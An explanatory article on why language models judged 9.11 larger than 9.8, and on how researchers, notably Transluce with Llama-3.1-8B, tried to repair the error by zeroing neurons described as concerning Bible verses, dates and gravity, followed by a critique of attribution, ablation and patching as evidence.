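# Neuron-level repairs of isolated reasoning errors in language models

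## The decimal comparison error and the parts of a language model

Language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT run on, are programs that take in text and produce a likely continuation. In 2024, many of them answered the question "Which is bigger, 9.8 or 9.11?" with 9.11. Read as decimals, 9.8 is larger, since it equals 9.80. The mistake attracted attention because the same models could solve much harder problems. Some researchers then tried to repair it by switching off the parts of a model that seemed responsible. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce tried this on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, switching off neurons (small computing units inside the model) that seemed to respond to Bible verses and dates.

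The question of which decimal is larger reached the public in July 2024 through a Chinese singing contest. One singer received 13.8% of the online vote and another 13.11%. Some viewers joked that 13.11% was larger, and a commenter suggested asking an AI, according to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024). Bill Yuchen Lin, a researcher at the Allen Institute, and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, then spread a version with 9.9 and 9.11 on social media. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral all chose 9.11. Zhang (2024), in *Large language models, not good mathematicians at least present*, found that eight of twelve popular models answered incorrectly. Newer models do better, and four of them agreed on 9.9 in a panel on the website of the AI vendor Opper.

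### Four readings of the same two numbers

The digits leave open what kind of thing they stand for, and the order of the pair depends on it.

| Reading | 9.8 | 9.11 | Larger or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | nine and eight tenths | nine and eleven hundredths | 9.8 |
| Date | 8 September | 11 September | 9.11 |
| Software version | release 8 of version 9 | release 11 of version 9 | 9.11 |
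| Chapter and verse | chapter 9, verse 8 | chapter 9, verse 11 | 9.11 |

Reading 9.11 and 9.8 as dates with the day first gives the same order, since 9 November also comes after 9 August. Dates, versions and verse numbers all follow the same rule. If the parts before the point match, the parts after it are compared as whole numbers, in this case 11 and 8. In decimals, the value of each digit depends on its place, so the comparison is between 11/100 and 8/10. The two rules agree on most pairs (both put 9.12 above 9.11, and 9.85 above 9.8). They can disagree only when the fractional parts differ in length, as with 9.8 and 9.11 or 7.9 and 7.85.

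Models sometimes follow the whole-number rule explicitly in their written reasoning. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) reproduces an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The answer first gives 9 as the part before the point in both numbers, then continues, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8." It opens by describing the task as a comparison of decimal numbers, so a simple misunderstanding of the question can't be the whole explanation. The written reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer, however. Ambiguity does seem to play some part, since TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that ChatGPT and Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot, compared 9.9 and 9.11 correctly once users added "in terms of numerical value".

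Models can also make the opposite mistake. When 16x Eval, a vendor of tools for testing models, asked which *version* is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose 9.9 and justified its answer by comparing the numbers as decimals. This was an informal test of a single prompt, but it shows why a good repair can't just teach a model to prefer decimal order everywhere.

An isolated error is a wrong answer on a narrow class of questions that the model has the ability to answer. The decimal mistake looks like one. *Number Cookbook* (2024), a study of how models handle numbers, compares such slips to those of a careless student who knows the method but still gets the sum wrong. There is also some direct evidence of ability. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 that differed in a single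 digit, such as 121 and 171. The model picked the larger number in 94% of cases when the units digit differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. But this result doesn't show that the model can compare decimals, because the wrong rule also depends on comparing whole numbers correctly. A model that treats the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers ranks 11 above 8, and so wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.8.

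### From the question to the answer

Llama-3.1-8B is small and Meta publishes its internals, so it is a convenient model for tracing how the question is processed. The model's text is first split into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 128,000. Levy and Geva note that Llama 3 8B has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so "9.8" becomes 9, a point and 8, and "9.11" becomes 9, a point and 11. The token 11 is the same whether it stands for a day in September or for eleven hundredths, and only the surrounding tokens can settle which. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of how models handle numbers, attributes the error to this splitting. On Ni's account, the model lacks a dependable way to get from the written numeral to its value. If so, a repair has no existing ability to bring out.

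Each token then becomes a vector, which in this model is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector passes through 32 layers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens it to a shared memory, since a layer adds to what is there and does not overwrite it. With *h* for the vector that arrives at a layer, the layer carries out two steps:

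*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention step moves information between tokens. It consists of attention heads, 32 in each layer and 1,024 in the whole model. At each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then copies in a weighted mixture of their information. The model produces its answer at the last token, so heads have to carry information about the 8 and the 11 forward from earlier tokens.

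The MLP step (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It consists of neurons, 14,336 per layer according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which makes 458,752 in all. In the textbook form, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of *h′*, adds a constant and passes the result through a simple curve:

*a* = σ(*w* · *h′* + *b*)

The number *a* is the neuron's activation on that token. Researchers also use the word for the values of other internal parts, including the residual stream. The neuron adds *a* × *v* to the stream, where *v* is a vector fixed for that neuron. A large activation moves the stream far in the direction of *v*, and an activation of zero adds nothing. Llama 3 uses a variant in which the activation is the product of two such readings, so it can also be negative and move the stream in the opposite direction.

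After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. If the next token is 9, the model appends it to the text and repeats the whole computation to produce the decimal point, then again to produce 8 or 11. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that each run uses only the model's weights and the text so far.

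The weights are the numbers by which the model multiplies, including *w* and *v*, and Llama-3.1-8B has about eight billion of them. In ordinary software, a programmer who saw this mistake would look for the function that compares the two inputs, might find that it treats them as version numbers, and could fix it by editing a line. A language model has no such line to correct, because its code only lists the additions and multiplications just described and is the same for every question. The cause of the output 9.11 is in the weights, which nobody wrote. Training set them by repeatedly adjusting them so that the model predicted its training text better. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Text from books and the web contains many dates, version numbers and verse references, so it would not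 be surprising if training had taught the model to order numbers with a point in them by the whole-number rule, but no one can confirm that by reading the weights.

Further training is the usual remedy. Ni's survey rates fine-tuning on varied numerical examples among the most consistently effective methods for existing models. However, fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model, and researchers cannot tell from an improved score where the error came from.

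### Features

Some neurons stand roughly for one concept, but many respond to several concepts with no evident connection, a property called polysemanticity. Researchers therefore can't count on finding a "Bible verse" neuron and a "decimal" neuron and checking which is active. The leading explanation is that a model needs to represent many more concepts than it has numbers in its vectors, so it spreads them over shared neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that this remains a hypothesis for large models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise for other reasons.

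Researchers therefore also work with features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for one concept, and it may involve thousands of neurons at once. The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector *h* as a sum

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

in which the *d*'s are directions from a long, fixed list and nearly all of the *z*'s are zero. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, ready-made autoencoders offer a list of 32,768 directions, of which they use at most 50 for any one token. The sum is only approximate, and Barez and colleagues note that many extracted features may play no causal part in what the model does.

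### Suppression and patching

A neuron can be active when the model answers 9.11 without contributing to that answer. To test whether it contributes, researchers change its activation while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

Suppression sets chosen activations to zero or lower without changing the weights, so removing it restores the original behaviour exactly. For a neuron with activation *a* and direction *v*, a value of zero removes the term *a* × *v* from the residual stream, and a negative value pushes the stream in the direction opposite to *v*. The effect on the answer also depends on how later layers respond to the change. They may compensate for part of it, which researchers call the hydra effect. If a neuron's activation is usually well above zero, setting it to zero can give later layers unfamiliar input, so some researchers substitute the neuron's average value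 instead.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes patching as overwriting some activations in one run of a model with activations saved from an earlier run on a different input. The decimal question suits this method because changing its wording can change the model's answer. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, a preprint on the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, Sandoval (2025) found that the model answered correctly when the prompt stated the question plainly, followed by "Answer:", and wrongly when it had the form "Q: … A:". He reports error rates of 0% and 100%, respectively, over a thousand runs each, but he had the model pick its most probable token every time, so the repeated runs add little evidence beyond the first.

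Sandoval saved activations from the correct run and wrote them into the wrong one. When he replaced the whole output of a layer in the later part of the model, the model produced strings of nonsense. When he replaced only the output of the attention heads in layer 10, the answer changed to 9.8. Copying that output from the wrong run into the correct one produced the error. For this question and these two wordings, changing the layer 10 attention output was enough to switch the answer in either direction.

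The two operations support different conclusions. If an error disappears when researchers suppress some neurons, the error depended on those neurons having their usual values. If an error appears when researchers patch activations in, those activations are enough to produce it in that setting. A part can pass either test and fail the other, because a model often has several ways to produce the same output.

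### The argument for repair

A repair is a change to a model's internal parts that removes an error across a stated class of questions. The argument for making repairs at the level of neurons relies on a comparison with software, in which researchers locate a fault and suppress its source, and the program then works as it should. This comparison depends on the five premises below.

1. *A few identifiable neurons go with the error.* Out of 458,752 neurons, some small group is markedly more active, or counts for more, when the model answers 9.11, and researchers have a method that finds it. If thousands of neurons each contribute a little, there is nothing compact to suppress.

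2. *Those neurons cause the error.* They might instead respond to the same things in the question as the real cause does. A neuron that fires on dates would be active on "9.11" in any case, whether or not it had any influence on the answer.

3. *With those neurons suppressed, an ability that the model already has decides the answer.* This is the premise that Ni's diagnosis threatens. It is also easy to mistake something else for its being true. The question offers two options, so any disturbance that pushes the model away from 9.11 will tend to produce 9.8, and will look like a recovered skill at decimals even if there is none.

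4. *The repair holds for the whole class of questions and spares other behaviour.* It should work for 7.9 against 7.85, in any wording, and the model should still know that version 9.11 came out after version 9.8. Any change outside the class that the repair was meant for is a side effect.

5. *Many errors have this form.* The first four premises could all be true of the decimal comparison alone, in which case researchers would have repaired one mistake in one model and would have to look elsewhere for a general method.

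## How the error was traced to neurons for Bible verses and dates

The argument for repair assumes that researchers can find a few neurons associated with the error. In October 2024, Transluce, an independent non-profit lab that publishes its tools so that outsiders can check them, released a tool for finding such neurons called Monitor. Its worked example was the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024) described the experiment in *Monitor*, which they presented as a technical demonstration. They tested the repair on a large set of questions but did not run detailed ablations, in which researchers remove parts one at a time to see which matter. Later work on this error builds on their result, but other researchers have since replaced several of the steps.

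The main difficulty is the amount of data, since 458,752 neurons produce more than five million activations on a question of only a dozen tokens. Transluce wrote a short description of each neuron in advance so that users could search for neurons by topic and switch them off.

### A description for every neuron

The descriptions come from a companion project on the instruction-trained version of the model, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). Choi, Huang and colleagues cut a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text into excerpts of at most 95 tokens and recorded which excerpts gave each neuron its highest and lowest values. The two extremes can occur on different kinds of text. One neuron, for example, had its highest values on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra", and its lowest on passages about Puget Sound and the Pacific Northwest. Choi and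 colleagues therefore described each neuron twice, for a total of 917,504 descriptions.

The descriptions were written by the explainer, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that the team had trained further for this task. It received 10 to 20 of the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly, with the most active tokens marked, and proposed a short text to fit them. A single attempt was often inaccurate, so the team collected 25 for each description and kept the best. Their scores could vary widely. In a sample of five for one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

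These scores come from another model, the simulator, which receives a description and a piece of text and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token, from 0 to 10. Given a description about deadlines and the text "Submissions are due September 1st", it should predict high values near the deadline and low ones elsewhere. Choi and colleagues ran it on 25 excerpts that the explainer had not received, of which 20 were among those that activated the neuron most strongly and five were random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. The random excerpts lower the scores of descriptions that are too broad, because these lead the simulator to predict activity where there is none.

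On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average score of 0.61, against 0.55 for those written by one of the authors, who worked from the same excerpts and could revise each description to raise its score. The comparison may favour the automatic descriptions, since the simulator had learned from similar ones. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated it with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which they had not trained for the task. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions are therefore about as good as a careful person's, but neither is very accurate. Even a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a neuron's activation, on text chosen mostly because it activates the neuron strongly.

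This was still a large advance on the work the method builds on. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. Choi and colleagues also described their whole model for only about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The practice has since spread, and by 2026 the open-source platform Neuronpedia offered data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

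The descriptions may miss the activity that matters for a repair. They cover a neuron at its most active, but Choi and colleagues found that neurons with a large influence on an answer are sometimes active only at lower levels. A neuron labelled "Bible verses" may respond strongly to scripture and moderately to something else, and the moderate response could be the one that affects the answer to a question about decimals. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single description tends to become a vague generalisation because so many neurons are polysemantic. In experiments with Monitor, Choi and colleagues found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and they suggest that these neurons may carry several concepts at once.

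### Ranking the neurons on one question

Monitor has a description of every neuron. To find the neurons that matter for a particular question, it can rank them by activation or by attribution, which estimates how much each neuron pushed the model towards its output.

Activation alone is a poor guide to which neurons cause the error. Sandoval installed Monitor's code and listed ten neurons that fired on the tokens of "9.11", first with the plain wording that the model answers correctly and then with the chat format, in which it usually fails. The most active, in layer 14, had nearly the same activation in both cases, 1.68 with the plain wording and 1.80 with the chat format. The other nine stayed below 0.2 in both.

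Attribution also takes into account how sensitive the output is to the neuron. For a neuron with activation *a* on some token, and an output token to which the model gives probability *p*, Monitor computes

attribution = *a* × ∂(log *p*)/∂*a*

The second factor is the gradient, which measures how quickly the logarithm of the probability rises as the activation increases slightly. Suppose the model has produced "9." and gives the token 11 a probability of 60%. The table shows invented values for four neurons.

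| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Attribution | Estimated probability of 11 with the neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 44% |
| B | 6.0 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 57% |
| C | −1.5 | −0.20 | 0.30 | 44% |
| D | 1.0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 77% |

Neuron B is the most active but has little influence on the answer. Neuron C pushes the model towards 11 by being negative, and ranks equally with A. Neuron D pushes the other way, so setting it to zero would make the error more likely.

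The last column follows from the formula. Setting a neuron to zero changes its activation by −*a*, so if the gradient stayed constant down to zero, log *p* would fall by *a* times the gradient, which is the attribution. For neuron A, log *p* would fall by 0.30, so the probability would drop from 60% to 60% × *e*^(−0.30), or about 44%. This estimate is fast because a single backward computation through the model gives the gradient for every neuron on every token. Measuring the true effects would take a separate run of the model for each neuron, or 458,752 runs for one question.

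But the gradient changes with the activation. If neuron A's gradient falls steadily from 0.15 to 0.05 as its activation goes from 2 to 0, the average gradient is 0.10, and the true effect is 0.20 instead of 0.30. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured such errors for attention heads in models including Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced a head's activation with one from an altered input and compared the true change in the log-probability of the correct token with the gradient estimate. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on a task of comparing numbers and on one of picking the right name in a sentence, but 53% on factual questions.

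Most of the error came from how later layers responded to the change. An estimate that allowed for this reduced the 20% errors to between 4% and 7%, but barely improved the factual ones. The simple estimate can also get rankings wrong. In GPT-2, it ranked one head 27th when its true rank was 7th. It may be more accurate for neurons. When Zhang and Wang measured activations after the neuron's own nonlinear step, as Transluce does, their correction made little difference, which they attributed to a nearly linear relationship there. Attribution is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist neurons, but researchers still have to change the activations to find out what those neurons do.

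Transluce's later work keeps the basic formula but computes the gradient differently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues treat the model's nonlinear steps in the backward computation as multipliers fixed at their values for the given question. They tested this on the choice between singular and plural verbs, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". About 200 neurons reproduced the choice almost perfectly when every other neuron was held at its average value. This lends some support to the first premise, since it shows that a narrow behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B can depend on a few hundred neurons. But they chose these neurons by their estimated effect on the output, whereas Transluce chose the neurons in the decimal experiment by their descriptions.

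### The three groups

Ranking the neurons still leaves the user with a long list of short descriptions to read. Monitor passes this list to a language model that Transluce calls an AI linter, after the programs that flag suspicious lines of code. The linter groups descriptions on the same subject and marks the groups that seem unrelated to the question. For a question about which of two numbers is bigger, almost any subject other than numbers would seem unrelated.

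For 9.8 and 9.11, the groups included one about the attacks of September 11, one about gravity and one about Bible verses. These might come from the American date 9/11, the acceleration of falling objects near the Earth's surface (9.8 metres per second squared) and the verse numbers 9:8 and 9:11. The date and verse readings suggest how the error could arise, since both place 9.11 after 9.8. The gravity reading does not, because it gives a meaning only to 9.8. The gravity group shows that the linter can pick up associations with no obvious bearing on the mistake.

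Choi and colleagues report that the linter sometimes fails to produce informative groups. It also groups neurons by the subject of their descriptions, so a neuron that pushes the model towards 9.11 can end up with one that pushes it away. Switching off the whole group would remove both pushes, and their effects would partly cancel out. Transluce's later system, described in *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by computing two profiles for each neuron, one of how much each input token contributes to its activation and one of how much the neuron contributes to each likely output. It groups neurons that are similar in both profiles, which separates neurons that respond to the same text but have opposite effects. Arora, Wu and colleagues say they often observed such neurons. The system still uses the 2024 explainer and simulator, but now to describe groups of neurons based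 on these profiles.

That work also found that describing neurons by the tokens on which they are most active can miss the influence of earlier text. The eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, activation depended more on text further back. A neuron that fires on the 11 in "9.11" may therefore depend on words well before it, such as "bigger" or the opening of the chat.

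### From a search phrase to 500 neurons

Monitor also uses the descriptions for the repair. The user enters a phrase such as "Bible verses", and the tool retrieves the neurons whose descriptions are closest to it in meaning. In the decimal experiment, Meng and colleagues took 500 neurons retrieved for a phrase, about 0.1% of the model's neurons, and set their activations to zero while the model answered.

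In this procedure, activation and attribution help to suggest a suspect concept, and the wording of the neurons' descriptions then determines which ones to switch off. The 500 can include neurons that are almost inactive on a question about decimals, so that zeroing them has almost no effect, and can leave out neurons that strongly promote the answer 9.11 but have descriptions about something else. However, because the selection does not depend on the particular question, Meng and colleagues could test one fixed set of neurons on many pairs of numbers, which is more convincing than picking new neurons for each pair.

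The Bible is a common subject in the database. Meng and colleagues report that about 0.4% of the descriptions concern it. That is roughly 3,700 of the 917,504 descriptions, so choosing neurons by a phrase about Bible verses selects only the closest matches from a much larger group. A random set of 500 neurons has 1,000 descriptions, of which about four would concern the Bible. Random sets are therefore a useful comparison, because they disturb the model while leaving nearly all of the Bible neurons alone.

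If a description is too broad, the search will retrieve a neuron that also has other functions, and zeroing it may disrupt them. Choi and colleagues concluded from their own trials of Monitor that steering a model requires descriptions that predict where a neuron is inactive as well as where it is active.

### The test on 1,280 questions

Success on 9.8 and 9.11 alone would prove little, so Meng and colleagues built a set of similar questions. Each one compares two numbers, X.Y and X.Z, where X runs from 1 to 20, Y from 6 to 9, and Z from 10 to 13. This gives 20 × 4 × 4 = 320 pairs, including the original. The team asked about each pair in both orders and in two wordings, which makes 1,280 questions.

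Following the whole-number rule would give the wrong answer to every one of these questions, but the model answered 55% correctly without any intervention. The error was also inconsistent in Sandoval's smaller trials. In the question-and-answer format, the model always failed on 9.8 and 9.11 but correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12.

The table gives the results, with the number of correct answers calculated from the rounded percentages.

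| Neurons set to zero | Share correct | Correct answers out of 1,280 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | about 704 |
| Randomly chosen | 54% to 57% | about 691 to 730 |
| Bible verses | 76% | about 973 |
| September 11, gravity and Bible verses combined | 77% in the text, 79% in the figure | about 986 or 1,011 |

Setting the Bible-verse neurons, which make up 0.1% of the total, to zero reduced the model's wrong answers from about 576 to about 307. Sandoval summarises the result as a 21% reduction in the error rate, but the rate fell by 21 percentage points, from 45% to 24%, which is a relative reduction of about 47%.

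Switching off random sets of neurons raised accuracy by at most two percentage points, against 21 for the Bible-verse neurons. Meng and colleagues also switched off neurons for other concepts, such as climbing, and this did not help, so not just any set selected by a search phrase would work. That comparison is not very demanding, however, because neurons for climbing are probably inactive on a question about decimals, and zeroing an inactive neuron has no effect. A harder test would use neurons that are just as active on the numerals but have nothing to do with verses. It would also help with another weakness. The correct answer to every question is the number with one digit after the point, so the model could score better simply by becoming less inclined to choose the longer number.

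Meng and colleagues give the accuracy with all three groups of neurons removed as 79% in their chart but 77% in their text, a difference of about 25 questions. Either way, also removing the neurons for September 11 and gravity raised accuracy by only one to three points more than removing the Bible-verse neurons alone. The September 11 neurons may still have an effect of their own. If they push the model towards the same whole-number comparison as the Bible-verse neurons, removing them second would add little even if removing them first would have helped.

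The 307 remaining errors could have several sources. Some may come from neurons that also push the model toward the whole-number rule but have descriptions about software versions, dates or nothing recognisable. Others may depend on attention heads, which Monitor's search does not cover. Sandoval corrected the answer for 9.8 and 9.11 by replacing the attention output in layer 10. The model may also be unable to compare some pairs of decimals, in which case suppressing neurons would produce a correct answer only by chance.

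## Whether those neurons cause the error

When Meng and colleagues set the Bible-verse neurons to zero, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. This experiment supports the claims that the neurons are active while the model makes the error and that suppressing them changes its answers. The researchers did not test whether the model makes the error because it reads numbers like 9.11 as verses.

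Activity alone can mislead about what causes an error. Sandoval first suspected that the prompt's formatting tokens, such as headers, were taking up capacity that the model needed for the numbers. They accounted for 75.6% of the attention output in layer 10 when the model answered wrongly and 59.4% when it answered correctly. But when he varied their share between 40% and 60%, the error stayed the same. Suppressing neurons gives better evidence, because it did change the answers to Transluce's questions, though several causes could produce that change.

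### Rival explanations

The most direct explanation is that the model reads 9.11 as a verse or a date and so orders it after 9.8. If so, it should make fewer errors on numbers that cannot be verses or dates. Transluce's questions allow a partial check because the part before the point runs from 1 to 20. Reading the numbers as American-style dates, which put the month first, could cause errors only up to 12, while reading them as chapter and verse could cause errors throughout. The explanation does not easily account for Sandoval's finding that the model always failed on 9.8 and 9.11 in one wording and never in another. The digits were identical, so the wording would have to determine whether the model reads them as verses, and it is unclear why "Q:" and "A:" would have that effect.

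Another possibility is interference. The two numbers activate neurons for verses, September 11 and gravity, and each neuron adds its own vector to the residual stream. Together these vectors might obscure a weaker signal about decimal value. If so, quieting any large part of this activity would help, whatever its subject. Transluce's control sets barely test this idea, because most of their neurons were probably inactive anyway. The combined experiment is a better test. If verses, September 11 and gravity interfered separately, removing all three should have helped clearly more than removing one, but the difference was small.

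Researchers can test for such general effects with a negative control. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of models that abandon their answers, removed a direction from the residual stream to see whether the behaviour changed. It then repeated the removal in a model where the corresponding direction had failed earlier checks. If that model's behaviour had changed too, the removal would have been disturbing models in a general way.

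The neurons may also have several functions, only one of which their labels name. A neuron that helps the model handle numbering in general, from verses to software versions, could easily be labeled "Bible verses" if its strongest examples came from scripture. Suppressing it would then remove a general habit of treating the digits after the point as a whole number. In that case, the model should also get worse at ordering software versions, and a search for "version numbers" might find neurons with much the same effect.

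The error may come from tokenization. Ni claims, without testing it, that the model compares the final tokens of 9.11 and 9.9, which are 11 and 9, and wrongly concludes that 9.11 is larger. He also says Llama 3's tokenizer helps models compare numbers, but Llama-3.1-8B still makes the error, presumably because the tokens 8 and 11 don't indicate their place value.

If the tokens alone caused the error, it should appear on every pair of this form. In the question-and-answer wording, Sandoval's model failed on 9.8 and 9.11 and on 10.9 and 10.11, but it was right about 8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, and 3.4 and 3.25. The way the numbers are split into tokens may make the error possible while something else determines whether it happens. This would fit *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026), which studied comparisons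 such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. The models' errors were systematic, and a mixture of rough cues about the numbers and the units predicted them better than exact conversion to a shared scale did.

These explanations can each be partly true. For example, the tokens could make a whole-number comparison possible, and neurons that respond to verses could make the model more likely to use it on some questions.

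### The one-sided question set

The rise from 55% to 76% could also have a less interesting explanation. The shorter number is the larger one in all 1,280 questions, so any push towards the shorter number will raise the score.

Comparing 9.6 with 9.75 would reveal such a push, because 9.75 is both longer and larger. The table shows the answer each of four simple rules would give. Under the reversed whole-number rule, the answer is the number whose digits after the point form the smaller whole number.

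| Pair | Decimal order | Whole-number rule | Always the shorter number | Reversed whole-number rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11 (wrong) | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 9.6 and 9.75 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 9.6 (wrong) | 9.6 (wrong) |
| 9.3 and 9.7 | 9.7 | 9.7 | no preference | 9.3 (wrong) |

Three of the four rules get 9.8 and 9.11 right, but two of those three don't use decimal value. Only decimal order gets all three pairs right. The pair 9.6 and 9.75 is also not enough by itself, since an unrepaired model that follows the whole-number rule answers it correctly. A convincing test needs both kinds of pair, and Meng and colleagues reported no such control.

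A moderate push would be enough. Suppose the model's leaning towards the shorter number follows a bell curve across questions and is positive on 55% of them. Shifting the whole curve by 0.58 standard deviations would make it positive on 76%, the accuracy Meng and colleagues measured. If the model scores 80% on a matching set in which the longer number is always larger, the same shift would reduce that score to about 60%. The apparent repair would therefore raise average accuracy over the two sets only from 67.5% to about 68%.

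Meng and colleagues did ask about each pair in both orders, so a model that always picked the second number would score 50%. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always picked the second number, whatever the values. Meng and colleagues could have balanced the lengths in the same way. Sandoval's five pairs aren't balanced for length either, since the shorter number is larger in every one.

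Meng and colleagues warn about a separate problem, overfitting, because they found the concepts on examples that they also used for testing. A phrase may work well on those examples partly because of their peculiarities, and the gain could shrink on new ones. Researchers usually guard against this by setting aside some questions for testing. In their later work on singular and plural verbs, Arora and colleagues chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and evaluated them on 40 other pairs.

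### Zero may be an abnormal value

Zero is just another activation, and an unusual one for some neurons, so setting a neuron to zero is not the same as removing it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, splits a head's output into its average and the part that varies with the input. Zeroing removes both, while replacing the output with its average removes only the variation. The study therefore treats a large effect from zeroing as evidence only that the model needs some part of the head's output.

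The choice between zero and mean ablation can reverse a result. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* compared the two methods on one attention head in a small experiment on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing the head's output reduced a feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its average raised the activation by 7%. These sizes come from a single run by a hobbyist, who warns against relying on them, but the disagreement appeared with all three autoencoders the hobbyist trained.

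Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a way to calculate how far from normal a replacement value is. They take two matched inputs that call for opposite answers. Let *a* be a neuron's activation on the input at hand, *a′* its activation on the partner, *m* the midpoint between them, and Δ = *a′* − *a*. Setting the neuron to a value *v* then amounts to a dose

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

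A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to its value on the matched question. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a question the model gets wrong and 1 on a matched question it gets right, so the midpoint is 2. Setting the neuron to zero on the first question gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2. This is past its value on the matched question and twice as far from the midpoint as that value is.

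If the model's answer then changed to 9.8, the neuron would have had some influence on the answer. But the change would not show that the neuron had stopped interfering, because the neuron might instead have been pushing the model towards 9.8 harder than it does on either question. The size of the intervention also varies between questions, and the researcher does not choose it. It may have been different for each of Transluce's 500 neurons on each of the 1,280 questions.

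### Later layers can compensate

Suppressing a neuron can also make it look less important than it is, because later parts of the model make up for the loss. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Llama-3.1-8B in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. They found that a layer tends to write a vector that partly opposes what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers was about −0.2, on a scale from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction.

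Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up and down. When they doubled it, the next layer counteracted it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer added output in the same direction as the missing contribution and so restored part of it, most strongly in the earlier layers. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that do not arise in normal use. They also scaled whole layers, so the response to zeroing 500 neurons spread over the model may be much smaller.

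Ahmad and colleagues argue that some later components oppose a signal all the time, so removing the signal reveals existing opposition rather than a reaction to the damage. They tested this by having four models judge statements true or false. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, giving a single neuron in layer 18 its value from the opposite statement removed about 53% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. A neuron in layer 23 normally worked slightly against that verdict, but began to support it as the signal from layer 18 weakened and then reversed. Of 81 such downstream directions across the four models, 68 changed in proportion to the change in the upstream signal, and 52 of these moved against the original signal. The evidence covers only one task, with the answer read at a single token, so it may not carry over to decimals.

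Under either account, the small extra gain Transluce found from removing the September 11 and gravity neurons does not prove that they are unimportant, since other parts of the model may have taken over from them. The errors that remained after suppression also do not show that the neurons had no role in those errors. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses this by removing one set of components, then looking for previously weak ones that have become important. It treats a component's importance as dependent on which others are still available.

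Patching may also change a model's behaviour by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, cites evidence for this, but Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers contest it. If the claim is right, a corrected answer in a patching experiment may come from a part of the model that had no role in the original error.

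### What a neuron's description says about its function

Even a flawless suppression experiment would not show that the neurons' label is correct. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) observes that interventions mainly identify which neurons a model relies on, without evaluating whether the descriptions of those neurons are correct. Transluce's result could therefore show that the model's answers depend on 500 particular neurons even if "Bible verses" misdescribes what they contribute.

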